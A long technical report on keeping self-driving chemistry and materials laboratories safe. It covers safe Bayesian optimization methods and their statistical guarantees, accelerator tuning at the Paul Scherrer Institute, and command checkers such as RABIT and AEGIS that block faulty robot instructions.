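*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) introduces TVSafeOpt, which accounts for drift in its calculations. It also requires the maximum amount that the constraint can change from one time step to the next. At each step, the software widens the old intervals by that amount before combining them with new data. It subtracts the amount again when deciding which settings are safe, to cover the next step.

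If the margin in the invented reaction can shrink by up to 0.5 K per trial, the guaranteed margin at the starting recipe falls from 18 K to 13 K after ten trials without a new measurement nearby. Settings could then be certified from the starting recipe only up to about 0.61 mol/L, instead of 0.70 mol/L. After 36 such trials, even the starting recipe would no longer be certified. TVSafeOpt stops if no certified settings remain.

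The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumed limits are correct. In a simulated example, the starting setting became unsafe as conditions changed. TVSafeOpt removed it from the settings it certified as safe, but SafeOpt did not.

Li and colleagues also simulated a station with three gas compressors that wear out while demand changes. The settings that TVSafeOpt certified as safe included 73.9% fewer unsafe ones than SafeOpt's, though some remained. However, TVSafeOpt covered 40% less of the safe region, and its total shortfall from the best possible operation was 74.9% greater. For a chemistry laboratory, replacing the reagent bottle every day may be better than accepting these drawbacks in every trial.

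### Too many settings

SafeOpt-type algorithms become impractical with more than about three settings, according to Fiedler and colleagues, because they search a finite list of combinations. If a laboratory shortens the list by spacing the values further apart, the search may never move beyond its starting point. In the invented reaction, the first trial, at 0.40 mol/L, certifies concentrations up to 0.70 mol/L. If the next concentration on the list is 0.80 mol/L, the software can't certify it, and the campaign stays at 0.40 mol/L.

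This failure is safe and easy to see, because the certified set stops growing. Leaving a setting off the software's list is a more dangerous shortcut. If stirring speed affects the peak temperature but isn't listed, someone can change it without the software revising its limits. Before the campaign, the laboratory should either fix every omitted setting at one value or show that it doesn't affect safety.

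Fiedler and colleagues also offer LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO for problems with more settings. It searches directly within a certain distance of each past trial instead of using the list. It performed only slightly worse than LoSBO with one setting, and they ran it on problems with up to ten settings. The safety proof still applies, but each trial certifies a smaller share of the space as the number of settings grows. If a trial certifies everything within a distance of 30% of each setting's full range, it covers up to 60% of the space with one setting, 28% with two, and less than 0.4% with six.

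### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop the assumptions about the constraint's shape, so their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, needs neither B nor a limit on the rate of change. In exchange, it allows violations in a chosen fraction α of the trials. It still needs a safe starting recipe and, if measurements are noisy, a limit on how often large errors occur.

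The software keeps a running total of violations, as the modified SafeOpt in the previous section does. Each trial changes the total by η(err − α′), where α′ is a target the software calculates to keep the whole campaign within α. The total determines the multiplier for the safety intervals. When the total is 0.95, the multiplier is about 2. When the total is 1 or more, the multiplier is infinite and the software runs only starting recipes. When the total is zero or less, the multiplier is zero, so the software accepts any setting whose predicted value is safe, however uncertain the prediction.

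In a campaign of 50 trials with α = 5%, η = 2 and a starting total of 0.95, the formula for α′ gives about 0.03, so each safe trial lowers the total by 0.06. After 16 safe trials, the software has no allowance left for uncertainty. A violation on the next trial would raise the total to about 1.9, and the software would then repeat the starting recipe 16 times before exploring again. The campaign can never have more than two violations, whatever the shape of the constraint.

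Like the modified SafeOpt, this method suits the invented reaction's purity requirement but not its peak temperature limit. The software becomes less cautious after a series of safe trials, and the method doesn't limit how severe the next violation can be.

With noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP counts a trial as a violation unless the reading clears the limit by an extra buffer. It then keeps the violation rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for setting the buffer from repeated measurements of the noise, but for 25 trials and a 90% probability, it would need more than 80,000 measurements to give 95% confidence in the buffer.

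One test of SAFE-BOCP used a simulated chemical reactor, where the algorithm chose the acidity and a temperature between 140 and 200 °C. It met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt, with a guessed B, met the target only when the noise was large, because more noise made its intervals wider. However, the "safety" constraint was that selectivity must not fall below yield, so the test involved no physical hazard.

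### Risk over many campaigns

Even if every assumption is correct, a small risk per campaign adds up. If each campaign has a 5% chance of a violation, the most that δ = 0.05 allows, and the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n campaigns is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If each campaign has a 95% safety guarantee and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as about 40% over 10 campaigns and 99.4% over 100. At the 89% guarantee from Tokmak and colleagues' experiments, it could reach about 50% over six campaigns. The true risk may be lower, because δ is an upper limit on each campaign's failure probability, but the theorem doesn't show how much lower.

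To keep the risk over 100 campaigns at or below 5%, a laboratory would have to set δ at 0.05/100, or 0.05% per campaign. This works even if the campaigns are not independent. The smaller δ also widens the intervals, so each campaign explores more slowly.

Campaigns in one laboratory often share a sensor, a stock bottle or an assumed rate limit. If the rate limit is wrong, it may be wrong in all 100 campaigns. δ doesn't cover this error, because the theorem assumes the rate limit is correct. Setting δ at 0.05% doesn't reduce a laboratory's risk to 0.05% if the laboratory has only a rough idea of the heat of reaction.

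### What a record without violations proves

A laboratory may prefer to judge its software by its record in past runs. If each run has the same independent chance p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate of roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible rate per run | Time at one run an hour |
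|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 12.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 4 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3.4 years |

Three hundred safe runs show only that the violation rate is probably below 1%. A laboratory that does 10,000 runs a year could still have almost 100 violations.

These figures apply only to runs of the same kind. Three hundred safe runs at 0.40 mol/L are no evidence that runs at 0.75 mol/L are safe. The count also starts again with a new solvent or vessel, or when control passes to an agent that can change the procedure.

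Runs within a campaign are not independent either, because each result affects which experiment is chosen next. To test a guarantee about whole campaigns, the laboratory has to count campaigns rather than runs. If the 300 runs came from 10 campaigns of 30, the chance of a violation per campaign could still be as high as 26%. The laboratory would need 59 campaigns without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that the chance is below 5%.

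Some violations may go unrecorded. With a measurement error of up to 3 K, a mixture that peaks at 103 °C could be measured at 100 °C and count as safe. The laboratory can reduce this problem by counting a run as safe only if the reading is 98 °C or lower.

A laboratory could test its own software on thousands of simulated reactions, as Fiedler and colleagues did, using the exact multiplier and limits it plans to use in real experiments. It should include reactions that break the guarantee's assumptions, such as one whose peak temperature suddenly rises faster above 0.60 mol/L. Such a test can show that the software is unsafe before any real experiment, but a good result covers only the kinds of reaction that were simulated.

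## How chemistry and materials laboratories handle constraints in practice

Laboratories described in the literature keep experiments within limits in four main ways. They give each setting a fixed range, build known constraints into the optimizer, train a model to predict which experiments will fail, or use safe exploration. Chemistry and materials science offer many examples of the first three. There appear to be few or no published accounts of a safe exploration algorithm like SafeOpt choosing real chemistry experiments.

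### Fixed ranges and known constraints

Laboratories usually start with fixed ranges because every optimizer needs a range for each setting. A-Lab uses a slightly more flexible version, capping the furnace temperatures that its agents may propose. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) recommends that laboratories enforce known safety limits and instrument ranges, and exclude impossible recipes, before the optimizer scores any candidates. It recommends learning only the uncertain limits from experiments.

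A separate range for each setting can't express a limit that depends on several settings at once. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reaction that can run in either water or tetrahydrofuran, which boils at 66 °C. Most optimization tools at the time would have applied a single range of 10 to 100 °C to both solvents, and so could have proposed heating tetrahydrofuran far above its boiling point.

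Hickman and colleagues changed their optimizer, Gryffin, to accept any constraint that a chemist can write as a short function that checks whether proposed settings are allowed. Gryffin draws random candidate settings, discards the forbidden ones and then adjusts the rest to improve their scores. In one version, it stops adjusting a candidate as soon as a step would break a constraint. In another, it moves a forbidden candidate back towards an allowed one by repeatedly halving the distance between them, until the two differ by at most 1% of each setting's range.

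The function for the invented reaction would need only one line, T₀ + 50c ≤ 101. With ranges of 40 to 100 °C and 0 to 1.2 mol/L, the halving procedure could produce candidates whose peak temperature is within 1.2 K of the limit. The software treats all allowed candidates as equally acceptable, so the laboratory has to include its safety margin in the formula.

Hickman and colleagues tested Gryffin on a reaction that attaches side groups to C₆₀, a ball-shaped carbon molecule. Molecules with one or two side groups are useful in organic solar cells, but a third makes the cells less efficient. The reaction runs in a narrow tube, and the software chose three settings:

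- a temperature from 100 to 150 °C
- a flow of C₆₀ solution from 0 to 200 microlitres per minute
- a flow of the other reagent, sultine, over the same range

The total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microlitres per minute, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. These rules excluded about 60% of the flow combinations that the ranges alone would allow. The goal was to produce a mixture containing at least 90% of the two useful products combined, at the lowest reagent cost. The C₆₀ solution cost about 63 times as much per litre as the sultine solution.

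For this test, Hickman and colleagues simulated the reaction instead of running it, using a neural network trained on 500 measurements from an earlier study of the real reactor. Gryffin stayed within every flow constraint. All the methods they compared soon reached high yields, but Gryffin found cheaper recipes faster than the others.

The lack of violations shows little more than that the code worked, because the software checked every candidate against the same rules that defined a violation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls safety with known constraints straightforward for this reason. The remaining risk is that the formula is wrong or the equipment doesn't carry out the software's instructions.

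### Models that predict failed experiments

Many constraints are unknown until an experiment fails. A material may not form, a film may peel off, or a device may short-circuit. Laboratories often call such an experiment infeasible.

The simplest response is to give a failed experiment the worst score seen so far. Wakabayashi and colleagues did this while growing thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide. A run failed if the intended crystal did not form. According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 35 growth runs were enough to produce films with the best electrical quality reported for that type.

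This method can badly understate a dangerous failure. If the third trial of the invented reaction burst the vessel, the software would record it as a 40% yield, the same as the uneventful trial at 60 °C.

A more elaborate method trains a second model to estimate the chance that each experiment will work. The optimizer can multiply its usual score by this chance, as constrained expected improvement does, or consider only experiments whose chance is above a threshold. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend thresholds when failures are expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from. They describe a real campaign that maximized the growth rate of silicon films while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges. With five constraints, requiring a 95% chance of meeting each one would allow up to a 25% chance of breaking at least one.

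Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, compared 11 strategies, including random search, on mathematical test functions with hidden forbidden regions. Each strategy had 100 trials per run and 100 runs per function. These are the average failure rates for six of the strategies on four functions with continuous settings:

| Strategy | Failed trials, lowest to highest average |
|---|---|
| Ignore failures | 63–94% |
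| Choose at random | 28–56% |
| Require at least a 20% predicted chance of success | 9–84% |
| Require at least a 50% chance | 9–50% |
| Require at least an 80% chance | 7–16% |
| Give failures the worst score so far | 3–9% |

Ignoring failures was worse than choosing at random because a failure left the optimizer unchanged, so it kept proposing the same settings. Giving failures the worst score avoided the most failures on three of the four functions. But this also made nearby settings look bad, so the search did poorly when the best setting was close to a forbidden region. Hickman and colleagues recommend moderate caution, such as the 50% threshold, for general use.

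By default, the strategy that multiplies the two numbers treats any predicted chance of success above 50% as if it were 50%, so an experiment with a 51% chance of working gets the same weight as one with a 99% chance. This keeps the optimizer from sticking to experiments similar to those it has already tried, which is sensible if a failure wastes only an afternoon but would be alarming in a safety system.

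Ignoring failures can even work best. One test used data from a search for drug molecules in which chemists had tried to make 96 of 270 candidates and failed with 25. A model filled in the results for the rest. The optimizer that ignored failures found the best molecule after testing about 21 candidates on average, and a third of its attempts failed. With the 80% threshold, only a fifth failed, but the search took about 44 candidates, so it had slightly more failures in total, roughly nine compared with seven.

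Atlas, the group's free software library for self-driving laboratories, includes these strategies. Its *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints* describes the default as giving an infeasible point a bad score, and lists instrument limits and failed syntheses as examples of infeasibility.

### "Feasible" usually means that the experiment works

In *Anubis*, Hickman and colleagues explicitly assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and they exclude safe Bayesian optimization from their study. Other writing distinguishes less clearly between these two kinds of violation. For example, Wakabayashi and Otsuka list unsafe operation alongside peeling films and failed analyses in a table of common difficulties, and they give the same remedy for all of them.

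| Experiment | What counts as a violation | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Strontium ruthenate films | The intended crystal does not form | No useful measurement |
| Silicon films | A quality measure is out of range | A poor film |
| Drug molecules | The synthesis fails | No molecule to test |
| Invented reaction | The mixture could exceed 101 °C if cooling failed | Possibly nothing, while cooling works |

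The last row shows why a model of failed experiments can't replace a safety limit. Suppose the invented reaction runs at 60 °C with 2 mol/L of reagent and the cooling works. The yield may be excellent, and the software would label the run a success, even though the same mixture would heat toward 160 °C if the cooling failed. A model trained on such labels would predict success for concentrated mixtures and steer the search towards them.

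To use these methods for safety, the laboratory would have to change how it labels runs. It could calculate the peak temperature from the heat measured in each run and label the run a violation if the result is above 101 °C, even if nothing went wrong. The model would still need examples of violations to find the boundary, which is the problem that safe exploration tries to solve.

### Why safe exploration is rare in chemistry

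*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* introduces safe Bayesian optimization with the example of a chemical reactor that must never exceed a critical temperature, but one of the applications it describes is tuning a car's steering controller. Wakabayashi and Otsuka mention safe Bayesian optimization when they discuss constraints, but the laboratory examples in that discussion all use other methods.

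Some studies apply safe methods to simulated reactors. The one Zhang and colleagues used had no physical hazard. *ECCBO* (2024) uses the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem in process control. In earlier work on the same problem, ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization often ran the simulated reactor far beyond its safe limits. In *ECCBO*, the optimizer instead chooses target values for the limited quantities, and a separate controller adjusts the process to hold them there. The search reached the limit on one concentration without trying any target beyond it. These results are useful for comparing algorithms, but simulations omit faults such as mislabeled bottles and misplaced probes unless someone adds them.

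Real examples are probably lacking because most laboratory chemistry experiments use small quantities and most failures waste only a sample. If a failed trial uses the same resources as a successful one, it is hard to justify an algorithm that needs dozens of trials to show that nearby settings are safe.

Many choices in chemistry also have no natural distance between them. SafeOpt's rate limit makes sense for concentrations of 0.70 and 0.75 mol/L, but not for two solvents, one of which may react violently with the reagent while the other does not. One of the *Anubis* tests involved 1,276 possible solar-cell materials, each a combination of three ingredients. Only 111 had passed the stability checks in an earlier computer screening, and a safe result for one combination would not have shown that any other was safe.

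A new reaction may also lack a safe starting recipe with good heat measurements. If the laboratory has such measurements, it may be able to calculate the limit directly and treat it as a known constraint instead.

Finally, caution can reduce performance. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* reports that in all the real-world benchmark problems analysed, the best design lay on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs. If the same is true of a reaction's yield, a safe search that stops short of the boundary will miss the best recipe. Researchers therefore have a reason to shrink their safety margins, so someone other than the person trying to raise the yield should approve any change to them.

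### Safe exploration on particle accelerators

The best-documented use of safe exploration on costly hardware is at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on two machines there. The High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) produces a proton beam with an average power of 1.3 megawatts. SwissFEL uses fast electrons to make extremely short X-ray pulses.

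Some particles stray from the beam and hit the surrounding equipment, which can damage it or make it radioactive. At HIPA, the software adjusted the strength of magnets near the start of the machine to reduce these losses. It monitored 224 signals, mostly electric currents and temperatures, each of which could trigger an interlock that stops the beam. It turned each signal into a constraint of the same form:

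gᵢ(x) = (signal − limit) / limit ≤ 0

A value of −0.1 means the signal is 10% below its limit. Where a signal had a warning level below the interlock level, Kirschner and colleagues used the warning level as the limit. They normally required predictions to stay another 10% below that limit, and they set up the model so that untested settings counted as unsafe until data from nearby settings indicated they were safe.

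The search explores one line at a time, which avoids the difficulty SafeOpt has when there are many settings to tune. It first makes a few small changes around the best settings found so far to find a promising direction, then tests points along that direction. In the preferred version, each new test can differ from the current best settings by at most 10% of the allowed range, because large jumps can disturb the systems that keep the beam stable.

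The first tests used a weak beam, five magnets and a deliberately poor starting point. Two methods without safety constraints triggered interlocks, at steps 12 and 19. A third exceeded a warning level without stopping the beam. All the safe versions reduced the losses without triggering an interlock. The versions without a step limit took about 1.5 times as long, mainly because the machine needed more time to settle after each jump.

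The second test used 16 magnets at full beam intensity. The preferred version completed it twice without an interlock, and Kirschner and colleagues report that it generally matched or beat human operators' loss levels. But another safe version triggered an interlock and stopped after 110 steps, and an ordinary search method did the same after 50.

The team had used weaker protection in the test that failed, combining all 224 signals into one constraint by taking the highest value and leaving no extra margin. This value can change abruptly when a different signal becomes the highest, which violates the model's assumption of smoothness. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either this or noise in a signal close to its limit caused the failure. The paper's summary mentions "up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints", but the 16-magnet test did not model the 224 constraints separately.

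Their safety intervals were also only one standard deviation wide on each side. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the true value would fall on the unsafe side of such a bound about 16% of the time. The margin, the warning levels and the interlocks therefore provided much of the protection, and the results provide little evidence about SafeOpt's formal guarantee.

At SwissFEL, the software adjusted the target position of the beam to make the X-ray pulses stronger. The paper gives the number of settings as 10 in one place and 24 in another. The software combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint, and the team saw no losses during the search. All three methods tested, including one with no safety constraints, reached similar pulse strengths, so the experiment shows that the safe search worked but not that it was necessary.

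### What carries over to chemistry

The step limit is the easiest feature to copy. In the earlier example, a wrong rate limit of 20 K per mol/L let the software jump from 0.40 to a dangerous 1.30 mol/L. With a step limit of 0.12 mol/L, it would test 0.52 and then 0.64 mol/L, where the peak temperature is only 92 °C. Accurate readings would show a rise of 12 K from the starting recipe. Subtracting 6 K for possible errors in the two readings leaves 6 K, which is still more than the 4.8 K that the wrong rate limit allows. The software could then stop the campaign before testing a dangerous mixture.

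A step limit can't guarantee this, since unlucky measurement errors could hide the problem for longer. It also can't restrict a change of solvent, which has no step size. But it has little downside in a continuous-flow reactor, where small changes settle faster.

Chemists could also check their models the way Kirschner and colleagues did for an accelerator. They plotted the settings that the software predicted to be safe, so that experts could look for mistakes before and during the search. A chemist would probably object to a plot that marked 1.30 mol/L as safe after one trial at 0.40 mol/L. The plots work even when the full problem has 16 settings, because they show one line at a time.

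Other features are harder to transfer. The accelerator's search began from settings that operators already used, and sensors measured the constrained quantities at every step. In the invented reaction, the laboratory can only infer the peak temperature. The search also needs many tests. With three settings, each round would take 16 experiments, or 16 hours at one reaction an hour.

Chemistry laboratories differ most from HIPA in what happens after a violation. At HIPA, the interlock stops the beam, and operators usually lose only the time needed to restart. A runaway reaction may continue after the heater is turned off, so an interlock in a chemistry laboratory has to act while cooling or stopping the feed can still bring the reaction under control. The optimizer's limits should leave enough margin for the interlock to act in time.

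### How often constraint handling fails

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys laboratories that work with materials such as gels and polymers. It claims that the most frequent failures in self-driving laboratories "involve constraint violations and brittle feasibility modeling". Brittle feasibility modeling here means using models that wrongly predict which experiments will work, for example because an instrument has drifted or a reagent has aged.

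The claim is plausible, but the survey gives no count of failures and no source for the ranking. Its references also need checking, because it cites a paper about electromagnetism to support the statement that constraints should be central to the decision problem.

Evidence from individual laboratories is mixed. The drug-molecule data support the claim, since 25 of 96 attempted syntheses failed. But a better model of which recipes work would have prevented few of the crashes at the Hein Lab or the overnight stops at A-Lab. The ranking also depends on whether failures are measured by wasted samples or damaged machines.

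Most of the survey's examples are experiments that can't run properly because mixtures separate, gels set too early or dispensers clog. The claim therefore applies more to wasted work than to injuries, although a clog can become dangerous if pressure builds up behind it. Chen and colleagues recommend that laboratories report how often they violate constraints and include failed runs in shared data. Those reports would be more useful if they separated safety limits from limits on quality and convenience.

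### Choosing a method by the cost of one violation

A laboratory can estimate how many violations a method is likely to allow and multiply that number by the cost of each. In the *Anubis* tests, even the 80% threshold led to 7 to 16 failures in 100 trials. If each failure wastes a $50 sample, the total is about $350 to $800, which may be worth paying for a faster search. If each failure destroys a $20,000 reactor, the total is $140,000 to $320,000. If a failure could injure someone, the laboratory should reject the method whatever the expected cost.

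| Cost of one violation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A wasted sample | A bad score for failures, or a model that predicts them |
| Hours of cleaning or downtime, with a reliable interlock | Safe exploration with a margin and a step limit |
| Serious damage or injury, with a limit that chemists can calculate | A known constraint that the software can't override, with an independent interlock |
| Serious damage or injury, with an unknown limit | No trials in the main vessel until separate tests establish a limit |

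Laboratories should judge the severity of a violation by the worst plausible case, because the typical one may be harmless. For the invented reaction, product purity belongs in the first row. Peak temperature belongs in the third row if chemists have measured the heat of reaction and in the fourth if they haven't.

Small-scale tests can move a constraint from the fourth row to the third. They can also support safe exploration if they provide a cautious rate limit and a starting recipe with a wide margin. Even then, the first trials should use so little material that the vessel and shield could contain the worst plausible release. If the laboratory can't arrange that, it should change the experiment, for example by diluting the mixture or adding the reagent slowly.

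## Checking commands before the equipment runs them

A safe recipe can still end in an accident if the program that carries it out contains a mistake. A command checker is software that allows or blocks an instruction before the equipment runs it. It can catch errors that optimizers do not check for, such as a missing step or a wrong coordinate.

### Why each device's own limits are not enough

Many devices have some built-in protection. For example, a robot arm can reject coordinates that would drive it into the floor. Wattoo and colleagues point out that such limits can't prevent accidents that involve two devices. At the Hein Lab, a robot arm broke the doors of a dosing device by reaching in while they were closed, although the arm's movement and the closed doors were each normal on their own.

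Researchers often add their own checks to a program, such as a line that blocks any dose above 10 mg. These checks end up scattered through the code, and the next person's program may not include them.

Built-in protection also varies between devices. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, whatever command the software sends. Other instruments only raise an alarm and leave the response to the software. Manufacturers rarely document which of these a device does, so a laboratory has to test each device before deciding what its command checker must cover.

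### How RABIT checks a command

Wattoo and colleagues built a command checker called RABIT for the Hein Lab. It intercepts every command on its way from a researcher's Python program to the equipment. RABIT divides the equipment into four types:

- containers, such as vials
- robot arms
- dosing systems, which add substances to containers
- action devices, which do things like heat, stir or shake

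Each type has state variables, which record facts such as whether a door is open or an arm is holding something. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true when it ends. For example, an arm may move into the dosing device only if the door is open, and afterwards the arm's recorded position should be inside the device.

RABIT handles each command in five steps:

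1. It compares the command's preconditions with the current state. If one is false, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
2. If the command moves an arm, it checks the arm's path for collisions in a simulator. Without the simulator, it checks only that the destination is empty.
3. It uses the postconditions to work out what state the equipment should be in afterwards.
4. It sends the command to the device.
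5. It asks the devices for their actual state. If this differs from the expected state, it assumes a malfunction and stops.

If the program sends a command to open the door but the door jams, the expected state is "open" and the actual state is "closed", so RABIT stops before the arm moves.

RABIT has eleven general rules, meant for most self-driving laboratories. Under one, a door can't close while an arm is inside the device. Another sets a maximum for each heating or stirring value. The Hein Lab added four rules of its own, including one that liquid may go only into a container that already holds a solid. The team took its rules from three months of recorded commands, the checks in existing programs, and interviews with researchers. When the recordings and the researchers disagreed, the team followed the researchers, which was sensible because a pattern in old commands may be only a habit.

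The invented reaction would need more than a maximum for each value. A command to start the reagent pump should have at least these preconditions:

- The stirrer is running and cooling water is flowing.
- The two temperature probes in the mixture agree to within a few degrees.
- The starting temperature and the planned concentration satisfy T₀ + 50c ≤ 101.

### What RABIT caught and missed

Wattoo and colleagues first broke each rule on purpose, and RABIT detected every violation. The harder test used their collaborator's 16 harmful program changes. RABIT caught 8 of them at first. After the team repaired it, it caught 12, and with the simulator it caught 13, or 81%. These are the results for the repaired version without the simulator:

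| Possible damage in a real laboratory | Changes | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to cheap objects or the surroundings | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT raised no false alarms during the tests. This matters because researchers who see too many false alarms start to ignore alarms or switch the system off.

RABIT missed some problems because it lacked information. In one case, two arms from different manufacturers collided because each used its own coordinate system. The team tried to convert both to a shared system, but the positions were off by 3 cm on average, so they settled for letting only one arm move at a time or putting a virtual wall between the arms. In another case, the program left out the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment carried on without one. RABIT could not detect that the gripper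 was empty because the gripper had no pressure sensor and the setup had no camera.

Other misses came from errors in RABIT's model of the equipment. The model did not account for the length that a held vial adds to an arm, so the vial hit the platform. The team fixed this error. One arm also silently skipped any move it could not calculate. If the skipped move was a detour around an obstacle, the arm could then hit the obstacle. RABIT caught this problem only when it used the simulator.

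Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating 81% as the rate RABIT would achieve in everyday use, because they have little experience of using it in real laboratories and no large collection of bugs to test it on. The later scores are also inflated because the team repaired RABIT after seeing the changes it had missed. The first score, 8 out of 16, is probably a better guide to how well it would catch new mistakes. Even that score may be higher because the devices' own protections stayed on during the tests.

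### Delay and setup

RABIT adds about 0.03 seconds (1.5%) to each command without the simulator and about 2 seconds with it, which more than doubles the time per command. For a program with 1,000 commands, using the simulator raises the total delay from about 30 seconds to about 33 minutes. Most of the delay comes from the simulator's graphical display, which the team plans to bypass.

Setting up RABIT takes longer. After 30 minutes of training, one Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering details of the equipment and around four more finding the mistakes in them, one of which was a minus sign in a coordinate that should have been positive. The researcher needed help to finish, but afterwards RABIT caught every unsafe action the researcher tried, including an attempt to overfill a vial.

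A wrong sign in RABIT's settings could make it approve a command that causes a collision, and the 16-change test did not cover such mistakes. RABIT also models every device as a box, although a centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere, and it does not account for people standing nearby.

### Turning written rules into checks

Laboratories already have many safety rules in manuals and on chemical data sheets. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn such rules into automatic checks. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, becomes a check that blocks a robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other.

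The test covered 100 simulated scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Checks based on the model's translations caught 41 of the 70. Checks based on correct translations caught 54 and raised four false alarms. The other 16 unsafe scenarios got through because the software had no suitable kind of check, such as one that tracks a reaction that gives off heat. Better translation would not add the missing kinds of check, and their absence is the most serious gap for the invented reaction. A chemist would have to supply the formula for the peak temperature.

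### When the recorded state is wrong

A command checker relies on the software's record of what is in the laboratory, so a command can pass every check even when the wrong bottle is on the deck. With liquid-handling robots, a person usually sets out the plates and bottles and then confirms on a screen that everything is in place. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) notes that nothing checks this confirmation, and that mistakes can cause collisions or send liquid to the wrong place.

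The record can also become uncertain partway through a run. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* describes communication failures after which a program cannot determine whether a device carried out a command fully, partly or not at all. Suppose the invented reaction is to run at 60 °C with 0.60 mol/L of reagent, and so peak at 90 °C. The pump delivers the reagent, but its confirmation is lost, so the program repeats the command and the pump delivers a second dose. If we ignore the change in volume, the vessel now holds 1.20 mol/L and could reach 120 °C. The program should check the vessel's weight before repeating the command.

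### Valid code that is wrong for the experiment

A program can obey every equipment rule and still ruin the experiment. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PCR, a method that copies DNA so that a laboratory can detect it. Each PCR test includes a control sample with no DNA added. If a robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, it can contaminate the control and make the results unreliable, even though the code runs without errors.

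AEGIS works with the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid-handling robot. Before a run, a language model reads the program alongside 22 written rules for particular laboratory tests. The rules cover, for example, when to change tips and in what order to fill the wells.

Setty and colleagues tested this check on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a planted error. All five language models they tried caught all 13. The models also flagged two programs from the manufacturer's tutorials that were supposed to be correct but turned out to reuse tips improperly. If those two are counted as faulty, the best three models had one false alarm each and the others had two or three.

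The written rules mainly reduced false alarms. Without them, the models still caught every error, but four of the five wrongly flagged six to eight of the nine correct programs. Simple pattern matching without a language model missed five errors, most of which depended on how the code ran, such as a loop that reused a tip by default. Each planted error broke exactly one of the 22 rules, so the test shows how well AEGIS enforces its existing rules, but not whether it would detect kinds of mistakes that no rule covers. A later section covers the further problems of checking plans that AI agents write.

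### Failures the robot's log omits

The OT-2 has no sensor that detects whether it has picked up or released liquid, so its log can record a successful transfer that never happened. Liquid handlers that monitor pressure in the pipette cost $100,000 to $300,000. AEGIS uses a webcam instead. For each transfer, it compares four images of the pipette tip with images of normal transfers. If the new images look unusual, AEGIS sends them to an AI model that can interpret images, and only that model can pause the robot.

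In a test on recorded transfers, the first stage flagged 23 of 36 planted failures. It also flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers, which is nearly the same proportion, so it would be a poor reason to stop a robot by itself. Setty and colleagues then tested the whole system on a working robot, with five runs for each kind of failure:

| Planted failure | Caught by the normal system | Caught when the AI model checked every transfer |
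|---|---|---|
| No pipette tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Too little red dye released | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Too little yellow dye released | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Too little water released | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No red dye picked up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to establish a reliable rate, since even five catches out of five are compatible with a true rate of 57%. The result for water matters most for chemistry, because many solvents are just as clear. Suppose the invented recipe calls for 10 mL of mixture at 0.75 mol/L, but the robot leaves out 2 mL of solvent. The concentration rises to 0.94 mol/L and the peak temperature to about 107 °C, above the limit. A webcam would probably miss this error, but a balance under the vessel would read about 2 grams low.

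The robot took about 13 seconds to stop after a failed transfer, partly because it stops only at certain points in its program. If it uses one tip for several wells, it could contaminate the next well before it stops. Such a delay is tolerable when it only spoils a sample, but a heating reaction needs faster protection, which the next section covers.

### Testing in stages

Both a new program and the checker itself need testing, and a mistake on real equipment can be expensive. Wattoo and colleagues therefore test first in a simulator, then on a cheap mock-up and finally in the real laboratory. The research group Systopia built the mock-up, and its web page *Robotic Arm Testbed* describes a practice program in which an arm carries a vial between stations for dosing, shaking and heating.

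A chemistry laboratory could add a stage between the mock-up and the first real reaction, using the real equipment with plain solvent. For the invented reaction, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Steps in the wrong order, an arm's path through a device | Slipping vials, bad sensors, anything nobody modelled |
| Cheap mock-up | Collisions between arms, damage to a vial in the gripper | Small positioning errors on the real arm, all of the chemistry |
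| Real equipment with solvent | Misplaced probes, wrong pump volumes, a stop command that fails | Heat or gas from the reaction |
| Real equipment with a small, weak mixture | Heat from the reaction at that scale | Rare faults, behaviour in a larger vessel |

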